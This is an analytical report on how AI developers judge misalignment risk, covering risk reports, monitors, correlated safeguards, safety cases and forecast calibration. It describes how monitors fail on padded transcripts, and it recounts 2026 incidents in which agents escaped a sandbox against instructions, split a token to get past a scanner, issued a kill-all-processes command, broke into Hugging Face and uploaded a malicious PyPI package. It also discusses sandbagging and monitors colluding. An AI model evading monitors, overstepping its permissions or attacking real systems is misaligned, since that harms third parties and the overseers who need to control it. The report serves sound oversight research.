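Anthropic mainly addresses evaluation awareness by watching the model do real work inside the company. It calls this evidence "inherently immune" to the problem, because there is no test to recognise. Real use has also revealed failures that did not appear in tests, both in Mythos Preview, which acted recklessly, and in OpenAI's model for long-running tasks.

A model can mistake real work for a test. OpenAI's models wrote that they were in a test in up to 23.5% of the real Codex cases that Hsu and Arnesen studied. If that belief changes a model's behaviour, a record of real use still shows correctly what the model did, but it is a less reliable guide to what the model would do if it were sure that the situation was real.

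Real use also covers only the work that people happen to give the model. OpenAI points out that its internal use reflects the habits of its researchers and may not match how others use its models. Two models may also behave differently in use only because their users and tasks differed. When a safeguard blocks an action, the developer can't see what the model would have done next. Some failures are too serious for a developer to wait for them to happen. Outside researchers face a further obstacle, because real conversations are private and, as OpenAI acknowledges, often only the developer can see them.

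For extreme or hostile situations, Anthropic therefore still relies on its audits and on steering. The model also seems most likely to recognise a test in these situations. Mythos Preview's unstated awareness of being tested was especially common when it faced shutdown, had great autonomy with high stakes, or came across dangerous information during a routine task. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores in these scenarios and in others, which is mildly reassuring. But Anthropic had not applied steering in its most realistic audit sessions, where the model works with real tools.

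## How companies turn evidence into a verdict

By April 2026, Anthropic had evidence from an audit of Mythos Preview, several weeks of monitored use, and tests of how well the model kept secrets. The company knew of weaknesses in all three. In its April report, it explains how it concluded from this evidence that the overall risk was "very low".

### Two questions

A model can do harm through misalignment only if it attempts something harmful and the attempt succeeds. Anthropic estimates separately whether Mythos Preview would attempt harm and whether an attempt would succeed. It bases the first judgment on the audit, the monitored use, its checks on training, the record of earlier models and tests of covert capability. It bases the second on the design of its monitoring and security, trials of both, and the same tests of covert capability.

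Anthropic considers six "pathways", which are things a misaligned model could do inside the company that would make a later catastrophe more likely. One is planting security holes that future models could exploit. None of the six is itself a disaster. Anthropic expects nearly all the relevant risk to involve one of them, or something similar that the same safeguards would address. The company excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people, but includes harm that a model causes as a side effect of a misaligned act.

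Anthropic also used to draw confidence from the limits of its models' abilities. The first of three key claims in its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), on Claude Opus 4, was that the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks. By April 2026, Anthropic thought Mythos Preview might be able to do everything the six pathways require if it had enough computing time, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. The company therefore stopped relying on all but two limits to the model's ability: it is bad at acting covertly, and it often fails on a first attempt.

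### From a clean assessment to "moderate confidence"

The assessment found recklessness but no hidden goals. Finding no hidden goals could mean that the model had no unknown dangerous propensities, that it had some but hid them, or that the assessment didn't bring them out. Anthropic chose between these explanations as follows.

1. It started from what it expected before the assessment. The record of earlier models and the checks on training predicted "with moderate confidence" that the model would not attempt any of the pathways.
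2. It was "moderately confident" that the model had not hidden anything, because a coherently misaligned model with such poor secret-keeping would have given itself away somewhere.
3. It could not rule out a propensity that nothing had brought out, since no assessment covers every situation. But its staff's real work probably included opportunities for all six pathways. Most of the remaining risk was that staff would start using the model in some new way. A backdoor that someone had planted by corrupting the training data would also be especially hard to find.
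4. It judged the innocent explanation significantly more likely than the other two, and concluded "with moderate confidence" that the model had no unknown propensities that would raise the risk.
5. It then added the propensity it did know about. A reckless model might get round a security restriction and leave a permanent hole, or start an unmonitored copy of itself to escape a limit on its permissions. Anthropic thought this possible but unlikely.

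The result was "moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview would not attempt any of the pathways.

The same phrase describes the starting point, an intermediate step and the conclusion. If the conclusion depended on two independent judgements both being right, and "moderate" meant 85% confidence in each (an invented figure), confidence in the conclusion should be only about 72%. Evidence that separately supports the conclusion would raise that figure, and Anthropic has some. Readers can't tell from the labels how much Anthropic adjusted its confidence for either reason.

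How strongly a clean assessment suggests that a model has no hidden goals depends on how likely the assessment was to find them. Redwood Research calls this the "reliability of the assessment" in its criticism of the April report. Redwood also doesn't consider current assessments critical, because models at Mythos Preview's level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe even before anyone looks at the results. If so, Anthropic's verdict could be right even though the assessment contributed little to it. The argument would be much weaker for a model that could cause a catastrophe if it tried.

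### Whether an attempt would succeed

Most of Anthropic's safeguards work after the model has acted. Monitors read records of what it did, and staff review its work because they know it makes mistakes. This is adequate if someone can undo the damage, as with a bug in code, but it is too late if the model has copied itself to an outside computer.

Other safeguards block actions. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems and requires a second employee to approve access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic designed these controls to stop criminals and unsophisticated insiders, and does not claim they would stop a state or an insider with lasting access. For the most autonomous work, it also uses sandboxes or classifiers that block suspicious actions. It thinks Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of these safeguards, because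 the model got past earlier versions while doing harmless work.

Monitoring also gets harder as transcripts get longer. On one difficult set of tests, Anthropic's original monitor caught 90% of the bad behaviour. When testers added 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless text on each side of the bad behaviour, the monitor caught 5%. A newer monitor, which reasons in writing before it decides, fell from 87% to 32%. Anthropic considers the padded test less like its real set-up, in which the monitor runs many times over one transcript.

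Monitors that miss some attempts may still be good enough if a misaligned model tries more than once. Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview probably would, and supports this with a calculation. If the model attacks with probability $p$ at each of $n$ opportunities, the chance of exactly one attack is

$$P(\text{exactly one}) = n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1}$$

The chance of attacking exactly once is largest when $p = 1/n$, where it is about 37% for large $n$. So even at the best rate for attacking only once, a model would have about a 63% chance of either never attacking or attacking at least twice.

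This doesn't establish what Anthropic needs, because the 63% includes a 37% chance that the model never attacks. Among models that attack at all at this rate, 58% attack exactly once. The share is higher at lower rates, reaching about 95% for models that average 0.1 attacks over their whole deployment. Anthropic adds that a model is unlikely to tune its rate so precisely. Its tests support this, since models that had to act at a low rate in realistic conditions, with no obvious source of randomness, almost never acted. A model that never attacks would be harmless, but the test results don't show that a model that attacked once would do so again.

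Anthropic concluded that its monitoring would probably produce evidence of blatant misbehaviour on most of the pathways, but it made no similar general claim about preventing such misbehaviour.

### Weak and moderate factors

Anthropic then went through the pathways one at a time and labelled each reason for reassurance a "weak" or a "moderate" mitigating factor.

| What the model might do | Moderate factors | Weak factors |
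|---|---|---|
| Do safety research badly on purpose, many times | No sign of the propensity; staff don't trust its work unchecked | Monitoring; training that rewards good work on similar tasks |
| Undermine a few important pieces of safety research | No sign of the propensity; monitoring | Staff don't trust its work unchecked |
| Plant security holes for later models | No sign of the propensity; monitoring; other security | None |
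| Corrupt the training data of later models | No sign of the propensity | Checks on data; better safeguards in future |
| Copy itself to outside computers and operate there | No sign of the propensity; limited damage if it succeeded | Monitoring; security on the weights |
| Run an unmonitored copy of itself inside Anthropic | No sign that it would use such a copy for harm | No sign that it would start one; monitoring; tracking of computer use |

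Of the 21 factors, 11 are moderate, 10 are weak and none is strong, so a verdict of "very low" depends on combining several imperfect factors. For the corruption of training data, the only moderate factor is the judgement that the model is not inclined to attempt it, so an error in the alignment assessment would matter most there.

The argument about bad research can hold even if the monitors miss some cases. Anthropic accepts that rare, minor sabotage could go unnoticed, but expects it to do little damage. Frequent or severe sabotage would do more damage, but researchers who watch the quality of the model's work would be more likely to notice it. In one of the few numerical estimates in this part of the report, Anthropic expects that sabotage could at most quadruple the time needed to carry out an experiment correctly on projects that are someone's main priority.

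Anthropic's low estimate of the harm an escaped model could do is easier to dispute. In April, the company argued that Mythos Preview would struggle to turn an escape into major or irreversible harm, and that what the company learned from catching it in the act might even outweigh the harm of a successful escape. By August, Anthropic had a more capable internal model, Model 2, and thezvi sees no reason to presume that an escape by that model would be anything other than "quite bad".

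Anthropic gives no rule for combining the labels. It believes the "very low" rating holds both for the risk its own systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and for the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices.

### The August breakdown

Anthropic structured the argument more formally in its next verdict, which is about Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2. It published the verdict, which covers the period to 15 July, on 14 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

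The August report first defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation inside a model. By the definition that thezvi quotes, a computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution. It counts even if the output looks harmless. Risk is then the total catastrophic harm to be expected from such computations after safeguards have done their work. It can be written as

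$$R = R_{\text{covered}} + R_{\text{other}} + R_{\text{engineered}}$$

The covered part is accidental misalignment that does harm through one of eight pathways. These are the six from April, plus undermining research at other AI developers and undermining decisions in major governments. $R_{\text{other}}$ is accidental misalignment that does harm through any other pathway, and $R_{\text{engineered}}$ is misalignment that a person or an AI model created on purpose.

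Anthropic divides the covered part among three kinds of misalignment. One is known, one is unknown and pervasive, and one is unknown and context-dependent. Each has three factors:

$$R_{\text{covered}} = \sum_{k} P_k \times H_k \times U_k$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability that misalignment of kind $k$ occurs, $H_k$ is the harm to be expected if it does, and $U_k$ is the fraction of the harm that the safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic rates the factors in words:

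| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Fraction not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, together with harm | Low, together with probability | Low |

thezvi calls the formulas accounting identities, meaning that they are true by definition and add no evidence. They do show which judgements the verdict needs. But nobody can multiply "low" by "low" without deciding what the words mean. Suppose known misalignment is certain to occur, and measure harm in catastrophes. If "low" means a tenth, the first row contributes a hundredth of a catastrophe. If "low" means a hundredth, it contributes a ten-thousandth, which is a hundred times less.

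Anthropic supports the ratings with eight claims. Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which here means the ability to undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on to evaluate and control them.

| Claim | How it depends on Claim 1 |
|---|---|
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Partly. Anthropic has seen no covert misbehaviour, and takes this as a sign that the known faults are no worse than they look |
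| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Heavily. Anthropic assumes that earlier models with such misalignment would have given themselves away |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Partly. The argument is a weaker version of the one for Claim 3 |
| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Heavily. Somebody has to notice at least one attempt |
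| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment | Heavily. A model with unwanted goals in most situations would be evading oversight in most of its work |
| 7. The list of pathways is sufficient | Partly. Anthropic dismisses several pathways because it would detect a model that took them |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Partly. An attacker would have to get the planted behaviour past the monitoring |

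Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. It supports Claim 1 with tests in which models were poor at reasoning without writing out their steps, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and picking the right moment to act. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now. He objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise these tests too, but he finds some reassurance in what Anthropic has found by examining its models' internals.

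Claim 5 contains a longer chain of reasoning. For reversible harm, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, that many of them would happen where monitors are watching, that the monitors would detect at least one, and that the company would then stop the harm. If each step had a 95% probability given the ones before it (an invented figure), all four would hold 81% of the time. At 80% per step, that falls to 41%. The calculation in the April report also doesn't establish that the model would make repeated attempts, which the first step requires.

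thezvi disagrees with Claim 6, because pervasive misalignment that had stayed unknown would by definition have escaped detection, and a developer is unlikely to have prevented harm from something it hadn't noticed. Anthropic claims only that prevention is "somewhat likely", and relies more on Claim 3.

He objects to the method behind Claim 7. Anthropic listed eight ways things could go wrong and gave reasons why each was unlikely. According to thezvi, success on those eight would be good evidence about unlisted dangers only if Anthropic had not prepared for the eight, as with a held-out test. Otherwise, they are the dangers it has thought about most, and success on them may be a poorer guide to the ones it has missed.

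Taken at face value, the claims would have made the covered risk "very low". Anthropic rated it "low" instead because it had become less certain, which it attributes to incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### Safeguards that fail together

The dependence on Claim 1 matters because a company with several safeguards usually expects one to work when another fails. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each of which misses 10% of attacks (all figures here are invented). If they fail independently, an attack gets past all three with probability

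$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or 0.1%. If every failure has the same cause, such as a model that hides its intentions well, the safeguards always fail together and the probability is 10%. Testing each safeguard separately would give the same result in both cases.

A partly shared cause is enough to lose most of the benefit. Suppose that in a fraction $c$ of attacks a shared cause defeats all three safeguards, and that otherwise each fails independently with probability $q$. Then

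$$P(\text{all fail}) = c + (1-c)\,q^3$$

If $c$ is 2%, $q$ has to be about 8.2% for each safeguard to miss 10% overall. The chance that all three fail is then about 2.05%, roughly twenty times what it would be if the safeguards were independent. The developer would do better to look for the shared cause, or to add a safeguard that the cause doesn't affect, than to add another with the same weakness.

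The same problem arises when a developer multiplies the chance of an attempt by the chance that an attempt would succeed. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is good at acting covertly. If it is, there is a 10% chance that it has a dangerous propensity nobody found, and a 60% chance that an attempt would succeed. If it isn't, those chances are 1% and 5%. On average, the chance of an attempt is 1.45% and the chance of success is 7.75%, and multiplying them gives 0.11%. The true figure is 0.35%, about three times as high, because a model that can hide a propensity from the audit is also more likely to get an attempt past the monitors. About 86% of the risk comes from the 5% chance that the model is good at acting covertly.

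Anthropic describes its sources of evidence as "often independent". Some are. Limits on outgoing data, for example, don't depend on whether a model writes down its plans. But training checks, the audit and monitoring all become less reliable if a model can hide its reasoning.

Another shared cause could be that Claude models judge other Claude models. They graded the audit, monitored training and scored the results, so they could in principle cooperate to hide misalignment. To check, Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose at random or by other methods that didn't depend on a model's scores. They found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering. The company also ran small tests in which a model acting as a monitor had a reason to overlook another copy's misbehaviour, and saw nothing worrying. But Opus 4.6 did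 most of the grading in those tests, and the scenarios probably weren't very realistic. The human reading is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a Claude model's honesty.

Anthropic also relies on secrecy, because its monitoring has known weaknesses that a model could exploit if it had information about them. Mythos Preview did not name the most important weaknesses when the company asked it to guess them. A single document with the right details in a model's training data could make several safeguards less effective at once, so Anthropic removed those details from the public version of its report.

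A fault can also spread from one running copy of a model to others, for example through shared code or messages. Anthropic thinks employees or monitors would probably notice if complex plans or unusual prompts reached hundreds of copies over a few days. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* finds this analysis largely good, but says it was added ad hoc and should have shaped the rest of the argument.

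### How other developers reach conclusions

OpenAI's three approaches to measuring alignment make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Fixed tests let the company compare one generation of models with the next. Observing models during real work avoids the problem that a model might recognise a test. Adversarial auditing by AI agents finds failures that would be rare in ordinary use.

OpenAI can also use one approach to improve another. For example, it turned the failures of its model for long-running tasks into new tests. The GPT-6.2 system card reports results test by test, so readers can see where the models got worse, but they have to decide for themselves what the results imply about the risk of serious misalignment.

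Redwood Research similarly judges that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 contains much more evidence about loss of control than xAI's card for Grok 4.1. But it considers Meta's report on Muse Spark notably better than either, because Meta combined its evidence into an overall assessment of that risk. A company that publishes only separate results avoids publishing a poorly supported verdict, but it still has to make an overall judgement when it releases the model. Outsiders can't criticise the reasoning behind that judgement unless the company publishes it.

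Google DeepMind has argued mainly from what its models can't do. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues tested leading models with five evaluations of their ability to get round oversight and eleven of their ability to reason about themselves and their surroundings. No model showed a worrying level of either ability. The researchers argue that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals its developer doesn't want.

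This is close to Anthropic's Claim 1, but Phuong and colleagues use it to reach a conclusion directly. Their argument is simpler because a developer that can show a model's inability doesn't need to estimate its propensities. But the argument stops working once a model passes enough of the tests, and the developer then has to find other evidence. A low score on the tests may also be sandbagging.

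### Safety cases and the dispute over numbers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British law has required one for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. A reviewer then looks for defeaters, specific reasons a claim might be false or might not follow from its evidence. Anthropic's August argument has much of this structure, with a verdict at the top and eight claims below it.

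Engineers disagree about whether to put a number on how confident a reader should be in the main claim. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, uses probabilities but does not rely on them alone. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they argue that no single measurement can capture confidence. They say the developer should show that the argument is logically sound and the evidence strong enough, record which defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) it looked for and how it dealt with them, and state which doubts remain.

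Probabilities can still pass from the smaller claims up to the main one. If the main claim needs every smaller claim to be true, and $d_i$ is the doubt about claim $i$, then

$$P(\text{all true}) \geq 1 - \sum_i d_i$$

This bound holds however the claims depend on each other. Suppose an argument needs eight claims and the doubt about each is 5%. The bound then guarantees at least 60% confidence. If the claims are independent, confidence is $0.95^8$, or 66%. If they are all true or all false together, it is 95%. So the same eight judgements can justify anywhere from 60% to 95% confidence, depending on how the claims are related, which is usually what the developer knows least about.

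Shared causes raise the chance that all the claims in an argument are true together, but they also raise the chance that all the safeguards against an attack fail together. A developer therefore has to know whether its argument needs every part to hold or only one before it can tell which assumption about dependence is the worst case.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI model cannot help with harmful hacking. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put numbers on their confidence, but trying to do so helped them improve the argument. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they had language models play a panel of experts, who gave estimates and revised them after seeing each other's reasons. They also proposed ways to decide which defeaters to investigate first and to explain the remaining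 uncertainty to executives.

A panel like this can give consistent estimates that are all wrong in the same direction. The models may have learned from similar text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different training and experience. The panel's estimates are useful as probabilities only after someone has compared many of them with outcomes.

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed published methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments and found little evidence that any of them could be trusted in practice. Proponents had usually presented one example in which the method gave a plausible answer, without a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods could also give implausible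 answers, and concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

Averaging confidence across dangers can hide a serious gap. Suppose a developer is 99% confident that it has dealt with each of nine dangers but has no evidence about a tenth. Averaging the ten, counting the tenth as zero, gives about 89%, which looks respectable even though the tenth danger alone could make the system unacceptable. An executive who saw only the 89% might miss the gap, which a reviewer who read the argument would notice.

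In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues (2026) make the more basic criticism that alignment researchers have borrowed the idea of a safety case from other industries without enough of the theory and practice that make it work there. If the criticism is right, more precise probabilities won't help much until developers improve the arguments that the probabilities describe.

These objections apply much more strongly to a single figure calculated for a whole argument than to figures for its parts. Testers can check whether a monitor catches 80% of planted attacks. A figure for the overall risk also depends on assumptions about shared causes of failure and dangers the argument has missed, which are far harder to test. A label such as "very low" depends on the same assumptions and makes them harder to see. If a developer gave a range and stated the assumption that would move the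 figure from one end to the other, readers could criticise that assumption directly.

### What depends on the verdict

The April verdict supported decisions Anthropic had already begun to act on, including giving Mythos Preview more freedom inside the company. Anthropic had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security while developing the model. It did not think these errors created a significant risk at the model's level of capability, but warned that the same rigour would be insufficient for much more capable models. Anthropic would probably rate such a model as riskier even if it behaved just as Mythos Preview did.

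Developers often have to decide about a new model before they can repeat the whole argument. Anthropic used a shorter argument for Claude Opus 5, which it released in July 2026. It reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had rated a very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new worrying alignment properties. This saves work, but any mistake in the verdict on Fable 5 carries over to the verdict on Opus 5.

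Small changes can also build up over a series of such comparisons. If each new model could be 20% riskier than the last without the tests detecting it (an invented figure), the fifth successor could be about two and a half times as risky as the first model. In April, Anthropic cautioned that alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning, so its findings do not automatically extend to similar later models. The reliability of a comparison therefore depends on the new alignment tests that go with it.

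Companies make some decisions before release. In August 2026, OpenAI held back a training run while it gathered more evidence of alignment. The finished model doesn't exist at that stage, so a developer can only use evidence about earlier models and about its own ability to notice and stop misbehaviour during the run. OpenAI discussed this problem the following month in a post called *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case for training would have to cover a model whose behaviour changes while the company is relying on the case, so it would also need to state what evidence would make the company stop the run.

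Companies write some rules for such decisions in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers what a risk report must contain, when Anthropic must publish one, and how outsiders review it. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees it, can request an external review, but according to thezvi it had not requested one of the August report. He also expects that a developer would change a threshold if a model crossed it but seemed harmless, and would treat a model that seemed dangerous as though it had crossed one even if it hadn't. The extra caution makes the rules safer, but changing a threshold leaves the decision to the same people who judged the model harmless, whose discretion the threshold was meant to limit.

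## Whether company verdicts can be checked against events

A verdict such as "very low" is a forecast, and the usual way to judge a forecaster is to compare many forecasts with what happened. Weather services can do this within months because they forecast every day and soon learn the outcome. AI developers have published only a few verdicts on misalignment, mostly about disasters they don't expect to happen.

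### Calibration and resolution

Forecasts can be well calibrated and still be useless. In an invented example, two assessors each estimate, for the same 100 models, the chance that a model causes a serious incident in its first year, and ten of the models do. Assessor A gives every model a 10% chance, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone identify the riskier models. Assessor B gives 80 models a 2.5% chance and the other 20 a 40% chance, and incidents follow in two of the 80 and eight of the 20. B is as well calibrated as A and far more helpful, because B's forecasts have resolution, the forecasters' term for how well forecasts separate cases where the event happens from cases where it doesn't. A company that rates the risk "very low" for every model has no resolution, even if it is well calibrated.

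A scoring rule rewards both qualities. It gives each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known, and the assessor with the lowest average penalty does best. Under the Brier score, the penalty is $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability of the event and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the assessor gave to what happened.

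| Assessor | Forecasts | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% for every model | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| B | 2.5% for 80 models, 40% for 20 | 0.068 | 0.228 |
| C | 1% for every model | 0.098 | 0.470 |

Assessor C understates the risk tenfold. The Brier score hardly separates C from A, but the logarithmic score does, because its penalty keeps growing as $q$ approaches zero. The logarithmic score is therefore better suited to rare disasters. It also rewards honesty, since someone who believes the chance is 10% should expect a penalty of 0.325 for reporting 10% and 0.470 for reporting 1%.

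Both rules require a number, a clearly defined event and a date by which the event must happen. Anthropic's ratings have no number or date, and the event is hard to recognise. Bowman and colleagues rated the risk of misaligned actions that "contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". If a model planted a security hole in 2025 and a successor exploited it in 2029, the 2025 verdict would look right for four years.

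### How many quiet years it takes

Suppose a developer did define the event and the date. The arithmetic would be the same as for clean test runs, with each run replaced by a model-year, meaning one model in use for one year. If the event has a 5% chance of happening in each independent model-year, the chance that it never happens in $n$ model-years is $0.95^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n = 59$. Ruling out a yearly chance of 5% or more with 95% confidence therefore takes 59 model-years without the event, and ruling out 1% or more takes 299.

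Anthropic published its first rating of this kind in October 2025, so the record covers only a few models over a short time. A hypothetical company with ten models in use would accumulate 59 model-years in about six years if the models were independent. But models from one company share training methods and safeguards, so a flaw in one is likely to be in the others too. If all ten had the same flaws, they would count as one model. The company would also have replaced all ten long before six years had passed.

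Years without an event provide little evidence about which assessor's risk estimates are better. If one assessor puts the yearly chance of an event at 1% and another puts it at 5%, a year without an event favours the first estimate by a factor of only $0.99/0.95$, or about 1.04. A year with an event favours the second by a factor of five, which cancels the advantage the first gained from about 39 years without one. A developer's clean record of one or two years is therefore very weak evidence about whether its "very low" should have been 1% or 5%.

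### What "very low" stands for

People can agree on a phrase but understand it differently. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, later asked colleagues what odds they had in mind when they approved the wording. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

A directive for US intelligence analysts now ties such phrases to ranges of numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its own table of phrases and ranges.

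| Phrase | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| "Almost no chance" (US), "exceptionally unlikely" (IPCC) | 1–5% | 0–1% |
| "Very unlikely" | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| "Unlikely" | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| "Likely" | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| "Very likely" | 80–95% | 90–100% |

A 15% chance is "very unlikely" in one system and "unlikely" in the other. Publishing a table also doesn't guarantee that people will use it. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) asked volunteers what probabilities they thought sentences from an IPCC report conveyed. Even when they had the table, the volunteers placed phrases such as "very likely" much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the range beside the phrase brought their estimates closer to the IPCC's meaning.

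Both systems also separate how likely something is from how good the evidence is. The IPCC uses "medium confidence" to grade the evidence and the agreement among experts, rather than to state a probability. Anthropic's "moderate confidence" that a model would not attempt something could mean a probability of about 80%, or it could mean that the model almost certainly wouldn't but the evidence is patchy.

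No AI company appears to publish number ranges for its ratings of misalignment risk. thezvi complains that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, which leaves the conclusion to intuition. Borrowing one of the existing tables wouldn't solve the problem, because the lowest US range goes up to 5%, and few people would call a 5% chance of catastrophe acceptable. A useful scale for developers would need most of its steps below 1%, perhaps with boundaries at one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000.

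### Anthropic's ratings in order

Anthropic has rated misalignment risk often enough to form a short series.

| Date | What the rating covers | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Mainly Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
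| June 2026 | A system card | Very low, corrected from "low" |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2 | Low |

The wording barely changed from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview, although the models changed a great deal. To show that it considered Mythos Preview riskier than its predecessors, Anthropic could only add a comparison to the same two words. With that comparison, the series distinguishes levels of risk slightly better than the ratings alone would. When Anthropic changed "low" to "very low" in its June correction, readers could not tell how large the mistake had been, because neither rating had a number attached.

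The ratings also differ in what they cover. Anthropic's February *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the ways a model might cause harm, but the April and August reports left honest mistakes out. The April rating covered six pathways to catastrophe, while the ratings before and after it covered eight. Each report also describes the past, so by the time outsiders read a rating, the company may already be using a newer model. Anthropic based most of the October 2025 rating on evidence up to 20 August, and the August 2026 report covers the period to 15 July.

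Anthropic attributed the August rise in its overall risk rating to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. thezvi quotes the company's view that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating of "very low", but disagrees. He argues that the overall risk includes misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose, which Anthropic rated "low" by itself. A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall risk could not have been "very low" whatever had happened in the tests. thezvi would call it "medium", though he still thinks a near-term catastrophe is unlikely.

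Raising the rating had few consequences for Anthropic. According to Axios, the company did not broadly slow its development, and it described Model 2 as one of many exploratory models it never intended to release. A developer that publishes a worse rating than last time deserves some credit for candour. But the change would be stronger evidence of the rating's accuracy if "low" required the company to do something that "very low" did not.

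Anthropic seems to have revised another rating after discovering a fault in its own safeguards. thezvi reports that the August report also retroactively changed a February rating from "very low" to "low", citing a passage from the report's section on chemical and biological weapons. In the same section, The Next Web found a disclosure that filters meant to stop a model helping with biological weapons had not run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. If that was the reason for the change, Anthropic corrected a verdict because it learned that a safeguard it had counted on was missing, without any known catastrophe. Outsiders can check premises like this one much sooner than the conclusion.

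### Three events of 2026

OpenAI's model for long-running tasks misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not captured. In one internal exercise, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the messaging service Slack. The model instead followed the benchmark's public instructions, which said to submit results on the code-sharing site GitHub. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could submit them there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. In another exercise, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them later, and it said openly that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

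OpenAI had published no overall verdict on the model's risk, so these failures don't contradict one, but they do show that its tests were too narrow. The company had limited and monitored the model's use, which is sensible for a developer that doubts its tests. After adding safeguards, OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and judged that everything the new safeguards missed was low in severity. One of these misses was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which did no damage only because it timed out. A stricter reviewer might have rated it as more severe, which would change any count of "serious" incidents.

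In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. In its post about the long-running model, dated the same day, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of safeguards since it had restored access to that model. Both statements can be true, because the post was about the internal use of one model and the break-in happened during a test, but a reader who took the post as a verdict on OpenAI's agents in general would have been badly misled.

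Anthropic's ratings did not cover OpenAI's models either. But the break-in made Anthropic less sure of one of its premises, that dangerous misalignment is hard to produce by accident.

In four further incidents, Anthropic's own models broke into real systems during hacking tests that accidentally had internet access. In the most serious, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. On 30 July, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. After a fuller investigation, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied on what Claude claimed to believe.

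The investigators re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same tool outputs without the earlier conversation, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. It also found that the model had been reckless.

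The incidents don't contradict the overall ratings, since no catastrophe followed and Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their tasks, worked together or tried to hide their actions. But they do contradict claims that support the ratings. Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, partly because it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated.

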